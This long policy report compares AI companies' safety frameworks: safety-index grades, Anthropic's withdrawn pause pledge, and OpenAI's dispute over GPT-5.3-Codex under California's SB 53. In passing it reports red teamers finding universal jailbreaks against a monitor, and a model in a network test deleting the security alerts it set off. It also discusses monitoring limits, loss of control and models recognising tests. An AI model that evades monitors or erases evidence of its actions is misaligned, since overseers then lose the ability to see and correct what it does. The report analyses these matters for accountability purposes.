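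| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. The scores follow the American grade-point scale, on which a C+ starts at 2.3 and a D- at 0.7. OpenAI, which had a C+ in the previous edition, fell 0.02 short of that grade this time, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 is far too large to be a result of rounding.

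Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credited it with a more detailed framework and with rewards for people who report catastrophic flaws. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. The second criticism is a little harsh on the December plan, in which xAI called its two limits criteria for deployment, though it allowed itself to override them. The June plan came out too late to affect the grade. In it, xAI partly addressed the second criticism by requiring that risks be acceptable before any release, but moved away from the measurable thresholds that the institute had asked most of the leading companies to set.

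The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers described a "moving goalpost" and thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks generally. Anthropic is the clearest case because it withdrew an explicit promise. Successive versions of Google DeepMind's framework also fit the description, although its original promise was weak. Whether Meta fits depends on whether a reader gives more weight to the deleted words or to the stricter triggers.

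Existential safety, here meaning preparation for AI that could escape human control, was every company's worst area. The reviewers credited some efforts, including Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests, Google DeepMind's plans for monitoring and Meta's new section on loss of control, but called the industry's measures "entirely inadequate". Some objected that "detection is not prevention". Researchers may learn to read a model's internal workings, or catch it planning harm in its written reasoning, and still have no reliable way to stop a more capable model from causing it.

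In both assessments, a company can be doing research and still lack concrete progress. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies described open research questions about loss of control, and tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. Concrete progress would be a safeguard specified and tested before the company needs it. A lab could fairly reply that nobody yet knows how to build one for a much more capable model, so the low grade reflects the state of the science. Critics would answer that this is a reason not to build the model.

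### How far to trust the grades

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. These views matter most where a grade depends on what a reviewer thinks a company ought to do. Two indicators, whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey, don't measure how safe its models are. But there are 37 indicators in all, and anyone can see for themselves what Google DeepMind and Meta deleted from their plans. A less worried panel might have given every company higher grades but ranked them in much the same order. It is hard to know, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential and readers cannot see how far the seven reviewers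 disagreed.

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, which may have lowered their scores in areas where public evidence is thin. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights for anyone to download, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. That warning deserves an answer, but the point about customers is weaker, because people who can add controls can also remove them. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse attempts to make open-weight models forget harmful knowledge. A developer also can't recall weights once it has released them, so testing before release matters more for Mistral than for a company that keeps its weights private.

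Both assessments also depend heavily on what companies write. SaferAI's study covers only documents. The index also considers conduct, such as which tests a company ran and how it responded to serious incidents, but much of its evidence comes from the companies' own disclosures. A lab with talented policy writers may therefore score better than it deserves, and a low grade does not always mean a bad plan. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) has published no framework, yet it got a D- for safety frameworks, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation. Agreement between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because the index grades frameworks under the same four headings that SaferAI used.

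A company can also change a detailed plan after it earns a high mark. Anthropic had the best score in SaferAI's study at the end of 2025, then in 2026 withdrew its promise to pause. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse that decision, but the institute's reviewers still gave the company a B- for safety frameworks, the highest grade in that area. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+.

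## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of any AI company, on 19 September 2023, and many rivals modeled theirs on it. The policy's best-known part was a commitment to pause, which Anthropic withdrew on 24 February 2026 when it rewrote the whole document as version 3.0.

### The original promise

Anthropic organized the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level required safeguards against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, and more capable models had to meet the requirements of higher levels. In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

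Anthropic also promised in writing to stop scaling up its models, hold back their release, or both, if it became able to build them faster than it could meet the safety procedures for them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical blog post from April 2026, quotes the promise, which includes the words "we commit to pause".

The commitment was nearly unilateral. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on GovAI's blog, identifies one narrow exception in the 2023 text, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless "clearly bad actor" being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much wider, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would acknowledge the danger from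 all AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle from then on. The exception was in a footnote, so few readers would have noticed it. The opening sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

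Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, and made it a reason to run more tests instead. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It gave a reason for each change. On insiders, it argued that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people getting around a model's refusals, and that a few employees capable of stealing the weights would hardly affect that danger. The argument is plausible, but the change will still attract suspicion because Anthropic made it in the month it had to meet the standard.

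The promise never forced Anthropic to pause, but it pushed the company to build classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content. Anthropic counts these classifiers among the policy's successes.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to carry out its plans whatever its rivals do, but it says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own.

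The most important safeguard that Anthropic moved into its recommendations was security for model weights. It recommends protection roughly equal to level 4 on the RAND scale once models can automate AI research. Williams and Freund describe that level as enough to stop theft by state-level adversaries. Once models reach that stage, the company itself plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security, keep and analyze logs of all its important development work, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. Its position on level 4 is now close to Google DeepMind's.

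Williams and Freund list several other deletions. Anthropic no longer specifies safeguards two levels ahead. Its policy no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons or mentions cyber operations, which the company had previously kept under assessment. Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing that threshold would have required it to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

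Anthropic deleted that last threshold at an awkward time. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026 according to the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this entry-level threshold, but conceded that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. To its credit, Anthropic had published a report on the model's sabotage risk without waiting for a firm answer. It also kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones.

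### When Anthropic would now hold back

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The policy's only promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors, and they apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic would cross the threshold in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five. In the second, the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest rate that developers sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers use three times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms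 make that power three times as effective. Effective scale then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 in two. Progress has doubled when the 81-fold increase takes only one year.

In July Anthropic added that AI's contribution doesn't count unless overall progress speeds up. If progress without AI had slowed to threefold a year, and AI brought it back to ninefold, the threshold would not be crossed. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

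Once it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, its obligations depend on its rivals.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk |
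| A competitor is close behind, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | Nothing about delay |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the other two. It describes the situation that Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. One careless competitor near the frontier would release the company from both promises. Uncertainty may release it too, because both promises apply only if there is strong or clear evidence about other companies' unreleased models and safeguards, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information. Anthropic also promises more broadly to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor adopts at comparable cost, but it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

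The weapons thresholds no longer trigger a delay. Suppose Heron, the fictional model from earlier, could help an amateur make a known pathogen but could not automate AI research. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections on such a model whatever other companies do. If the red team kept getting past those protections, the appendix wouldn't apply, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause at any time, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so in other cases. Every company is free to do that, so this wording doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause.

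*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic stated that it had met the trigger's research threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think this model had crossed the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) had argued days before that the company already appeared to have crossed it, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that this had happened by July.

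Both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because one is about the pace of research and the other is about a single model. But the promises to delay depend on the phrase "highly capable", and the policy doesn't make clear whether faster progress alone makes any particular model meet that description. If faster progress is enough, the first condition for a delay has been met, and the remaining condition depends on Anthropic's judgment of its rivals.

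### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic offered more disclosure in place of the old promise, and now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model at release, a Risk Report covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August has more than sixty pages on misalignment alone. It breaks the argument that the risk is low into eight claims, then lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes.

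Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report and decide what the company does next. The procedure is stricter if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high risk on the world but goes ahead partly because its rivals' systems would impose it anyway. Anthropic must then describe its rivals' safeguards as far as it knows them, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the ordinary shareholder structure, must both approve the report. These duties are much like the ones in the old footnote, but Anthropic now promises to explain publicly why it went ahead in a situation where it had once promised to stop.

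External review is mandatory only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not properly judge the conclusions. The Trust may also request a review, and since April it has had to approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and publish their findings. Anthropic started seeking such reviews before it had to, which suggests that it wanted more than praise. An early one, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

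The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. Some are precise enough that a reader could tell if the company missed them. One goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters, by 1 January 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it completed this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Although Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, a goal with a date and a comparison is easier to check than the old requirements for ASL-4, which the company never finished writing.

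### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that if it stopped to improve its safeguards while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It would be in the position of the lab in the two-lab example that holds back alone and gets 0. Anthropic concedes in the policy that such a situation "has not yet arisen" but treats it as likely enough to prepare for.

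The argument depends on the predictions that a pause by Anthropic would not lead anyone else to slow down, and that having Anthropic at the frontier reduces risk more than its participation in the race increases it. No policy document can confirm either prediction, and a critic can reject both while accepting the payoffs in the example.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a forum post on the day of its release. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer with its "escape clause". He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He also doubts that the race is really a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma, whereas the policy cites a "collective action problem" to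 justify the rewrite. If some rivals prefer to race regardless, conditional promises like those that labs made later in 2026 will seldom bind Anthropic. Karnofsky expects little from the appendix on competitors, which he sees more as a signal of intentions than as a solution.

The second argument is that the thresholds proved hard to measure. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. But when its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and the results didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are released before the trials finish. Karnofsky concludes that a company that paused as soon as it became worried would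 be doing so long before it could convince anyone else, and would seem to be crying wolf.

Outside evidence supports much of this. Bengio and colleagues describe several developers facing the same uncertainty in 2025, and Anthropic had reported its difficulty with Opus 4.6 before it announced the rewrite. But uncertainty explains only why the thresholds failed to persuade others. Anthropic was already handling it internally by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out the danger. The promise to pause became a problem when the next set of safeguards looked unattainable.

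Karnofsky's third argument is that rigid rules had begun to distort safety work. Staff understood ASL-4 to require protecting model weights against state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance they would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in time without a pause that might last years, or security restrictions so severe that they would have much the same effect. He says the choice was between long shots that would probably waste effort and gradual improvements that would fall short of the requirement. He also worries that the focus on protecting weights drew attention from less glamorous security work.

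The rules also affected judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky felt "enormous" pressure to find that it had not. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. Outsiders have only his word for the pressure, but his account is probably true, because an executive gains little by inventing an embarrassing story about his own company's risk assessments. Dropping the pause may not have been the only remedy, since Anthropic could have kept the rule and let an independent body decide when a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky would presumably answer that few organizations were qualified for the job and free of conflicts of interest, and that the safeguards would still have been out of reach.

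He considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke its exception, but decided against it. He argued that abandoning a rule the first time it became burdensome would convince other companies that such rules are worthless, and that revising it openly in advance would do less damage.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics mainly object to how Anthropic had described the policy to people whose support it wanted. In 2023 someone objected online that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", pointed to the sentence about pausing and called the objection lazy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound to resist the Sirens. He says some also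 told him that they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers.

Habryka argues that Anthropic gained a great deal from its promise to pause, because people who feared AI became more willing to work there, or at least stopped criticizing those who did. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* compares the episode with an earlier belief, widespread among the company's supporters, that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic may never have promised that explicitly, but its supporters made career decisions based on that belief, and the company did little to correct them.

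In Anthropic's defense, the policy always allowed revision. Hubinger says he was only explaining where the lines were and never claimed that Anthropic couldn't move them. Karnofsky wrote that he had always expected large changes to a first attempt, and that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what or who made important plans because of it. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, because this revision took a year of effort.

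Karnofsky called the old commitments to pause "implied", but Anthropic had written "we commit to pause", so readers were right to take it as a promise. By October 2024 the promise was no longer unconditional, because the footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. But when Anthropic removed the promise in 2026, it did not claim that any rival had met that condition, so the exception doesn't show that it kept its word. Anthropic's right to revise the policy is a better defense, and it fully answers the charge that the company violated its own rules. But that right also meant the company could cancel the pause whenever its leaders and board thought pausing unwise, as skeptics had suspected in 2023.

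Hubinger's public comments show at least one senior employee presenting the pause as firm and ridiculing doubts about it. Habryka's account of his private conversations rests on his memory. We don't know how many people took jobs or gave support because of the promise. Karnofsky partly concedes the central point. He wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

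Many of the critics don't want the promise back. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026. He thinks the new commitments still have some value, especially those that let third parties verify what Anthropic discloses about risks.

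Williams and Freund came to a similar view after a "rather negative" first reaction. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else, which they preferred. They had never thought a pause likely, and they considered honesty about this better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

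They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing one in breach of a pause commitment would have caused a scandal, and releasing one with a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits the risk is high and justifies the release anyway will not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the added transparency. Their most practical criticism is that Anthropic could easily have promised more. It could have guaranteed a minimum level of spending or staff for the safety goals in its Roadmap, which have no such guarantee, or required the board's approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. Neither promise would have required a pause or depended on what rivals did.

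Williams and Freund also accept Anthropic's position on collective action, and argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should have been campaigning for it harder in early 2026. Anthropic went somewhat further in October, when it added a goal to the Roadmap of producing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

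*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* places more hope in a lab making a real sacrifice today than in its promise to make one later. It predicts that Anthropic will use its competitors' behavior as an excuse to proceed almost regardless of risk, and promises a public admission of error if the company ever pauses for an extended period at a real sacrifice to itself. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November and might extend it if its safety work had not progressed enough by January.

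## OpenAI's framework, GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without a safeguard that OpenAI's own framework required. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause that same month, but OpenAI's framework was still in force. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation and the company's denial. A year earlier, the allegation could have harmed only OpenAI's reputation, but California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so The Midas Project was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

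### The Preparedness Framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm that involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds in each of the three areas it tracks. A model is High if it significantly worsens an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a kind of danger with no precedent.

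| Area | A High model can | OpenAI then requires | A Critical model can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Help a novice with basic technical training make a known threat | Security for the model; misuse safeguards before release | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Security; misuse safeguards before release; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack |
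| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security | Automate AI research fully, or make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Misuse safeguards protect against people who want to use a model to do harm, while misalignment safeguards protect against a model that might deceive its developers or try to escape their control.

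OpenAI must have safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In 2025 it had not yet decided what those safeguards should be, so its rule in all three areas was to "halt further development" until it had. Google DeepMind and Meta have both removed similar wording from their plans. OpenAI's promise is still weaker than it sounds, because the company can end the halt by writing the missing standard itself. OpenAI had no Critical models in 2025. Its first was Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026, two weeks after the company disclosed a pause in some of its training.

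A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and safeguards for each model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and makes every final decision. That person may reject the group's advice or decide without it, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. This process is admirably clear compared with Google DeepMind's unnamed "governance function", but it gives the decision to the person who probably feels the most commercial pressure to release the model.

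### If a rival goes first

OpenAI may relax its requirements in response to a competitor. If it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has produced a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and provide evidence that they are.

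Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 out of 100 attempts to get weapons advice from a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 40. Anyone who wants the advice can get it from the rival, so OpenAI could argue that its stricter safeguards achieve little. The clause would let OpenAI weaken them until they stop only 41, just above the rival's 40. If a third company then released a model that stopped only 10, OpenAI could make the same argument.

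The clause is narrower than similar exceptions elsewhere. Anthropic's 2024 footnote also applied when a rival was about to cross a threshold, and Google DeepMind may count its security as adequate if it matches what others do. OpenAI has to wait until the event has happened, and the public would know that it had used the clause. However, OpenAI decides whether each condition holds, and there is no agreed way to measure "more protective".

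Another passage may matter more in practice. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from comparable models that other companies have deployed. A careless rival could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, which does not require the public announcement.

### What California requires

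California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about four months to do that many. The main duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

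SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The law does not set thresholds or require any particular safeguard. A company must also publish a report with each new frontier model, which can be a system card, and send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

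A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish or report required information, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or does not comply with its own framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its seriousness. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so neither a rival nor a group like The Midas Project could take OpenAI to court under this provision. The law also protects employees who assess these risks from retaliation for reporting a violation, and lets them sue if they are retaliated against.

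*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for The Midas Project, compares the maximum fine with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. It would be like fining someone with $100,000 about 14 cents. A fine of this size would hardly change the calculation in the two-lab example. A court case could hurt OpenAI much more by damaging its reputation, and it would also make the company produce evidence.

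SB 53's greatest weakness is that it holds a company to its current framework but lets the company change that framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, both to address opponents' concerns.

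### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state could not yet enforce it in late 2026. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both state laws could be short-lived, since the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws.

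The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The Act gave the European Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The code also covers more than California's law does. For example, signatories have to assess the risks of harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

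### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company was not certain the model had reached that level, but could not rule this out because the model was the first to pass the preset threshold on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

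OpenAI had the safeguards against misuse that the rating called for. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically and asked heavy users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. But red teamers who spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor found six "universal" jailbreaks, which worked on every sample request they tried. The UK AI Security Institute found one in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged that it had reduced the risk enough, partly because it expected to detect people who used such methods.

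The Midas Project's complaint was about misalignment. OpenAI's table of requirements for a High cyber model lists safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". This requirement concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, so strictly speaking the alleged breach was the internal use rather than the public release. OpenAI was monitoring that use but reviewed the model's actions only afterward. It conceded in the system card that such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way an adequate case for internal deployment would require.

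OpenAI argued that it didn't need the safeguards. In the next column of the same table, it had written that models able to get around its technical controls could undermine its management of every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

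### One sentence, two readings

The Midas Project's reading fits the table better. The requirements column already includes conditions such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could easily have added "if the model also has long-range autonomy" there. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, interpreted the table as requiring misalignment safeguards for a High cyber rating, but qualified this with "probably". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, found the wording unambiguous, and Gallagher reports that the AI safety writers Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed.

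OpenAI's reading also has some support. The table gives only one reason to fear a misaligned model, in the sentence about autonomy, and a safeguard normally addresses the danger described beside it. Elsewhere, the framework lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy when a model is also High or Critical in some area. This passage fits a requirement that both conditions hold, though it can also be read as asking for a report on every High model.

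The framework lets OpenAI meet the misalignment standard by showing that a model cannot act autonomously. With good evidence of that, OpenAI would have complied under either reading, so the choice between them matters only if its evidence was poor.

| What OpenAI can establish | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model has long-range autonomy | It needs other misalignment safeguards | It needs other misalignment safeguards |
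| The model lacks it | OpenAI can meet the standard by documenting this | No safeguards required |
| The tests cannot settle the question | OpenAI is in breach unless it has other adequate safeguards | No safeguards required, if OpenAI may assume that the model lacks it |

GPT-5.3-Codex was in the last row. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The model solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage cyber scenarios run by Irregular, a security lab, but OpenAI thought its results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one of those network tests, the model found a key in a log, used it to get into the security system and deleted the alerts it had set off. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks for tens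 of hours.

OpenAI had applied the misuse safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model was High. It did not take the same precaution with autonomy. If it had, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading. This may be partly because safeguards on internal use can slow the company's own engineers, but that is a guess.

The Midas Project also argued that if the rule really was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch. The argument is strong because SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to amend the sentence, launch the model and publish a justification within 30 days. Instead, OpenAI explained its "intended meaning" in the system card for the model that the rule was supposed to constrain. That was still better than concealing the problem, and outsiders would have had much less to argue about without the system card's admissions.

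SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The ambiguity of OpenAI's rule might therefore help the company defend its claim to have complied, but the law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court that adopted The Midas Project's reading could find a violation even if OpenAI had honestly misread its own rule.

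No court ruling on the question has been reported. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard. OpenAI had promised in February to make the rule clearer. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

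### Does the law reward vagueness?

SB 53 makes precise promises a legal risk, so companies have a reason to keep them out of any document the law covers. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal purposes.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The promise to pause was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was voluntary, so SB 53 was probably no obstacle to withdrawing the promise.

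On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the company's framework under the California law. The second of its three cyber tiers is worded much like the Preparedness Framework's High threshold. But the Preparedness Framework lists particular safeguards, while in the new document OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures to bring risk down to "acceptable levels". The new framework has no rule about halting development at the top tier. It also omits the disputed requirement, so The Midas Project could not have cited that requirement if this had been OpenAI's legal framework in February.

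OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for the separate legal document, since California and the EU define the risks differently from OpenAI and one document can serve both. The legal document also covers more risks than the Preparedness Framework, including manipulation and nuclear weapons, and it counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths as severe. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older framework "the foundation" of its approach. But none of this required OpenAI to leave out its specific promises, and it chose not to copy the table of safeguards into the legal document.

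Promises moved out of the legal document may still be partly subject to SB 53, which forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. If OpenAI announced that it had followed the Preparedness Framework when it knew it had not, the attorney general might have a case. But a misleading statement would be harder to prove than a broken rule, and a company can avoid that legal risk by saying less.

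Gallagher proposes legal minimum standards, since a company would gain nothing by leaving a safeguard out of its plan if the law required it anyway. The policy analyst Dean Ball had already argued that SB 53 is better for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know which are best. Gallagher accepts that officials should not write the technical rules and suggests copying American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Such a board would have had no better test of long-range autonomy in February 2026 than OpenAI did, but it could have decided beforehand whether a company without a good test must assume that its model is autonomous.

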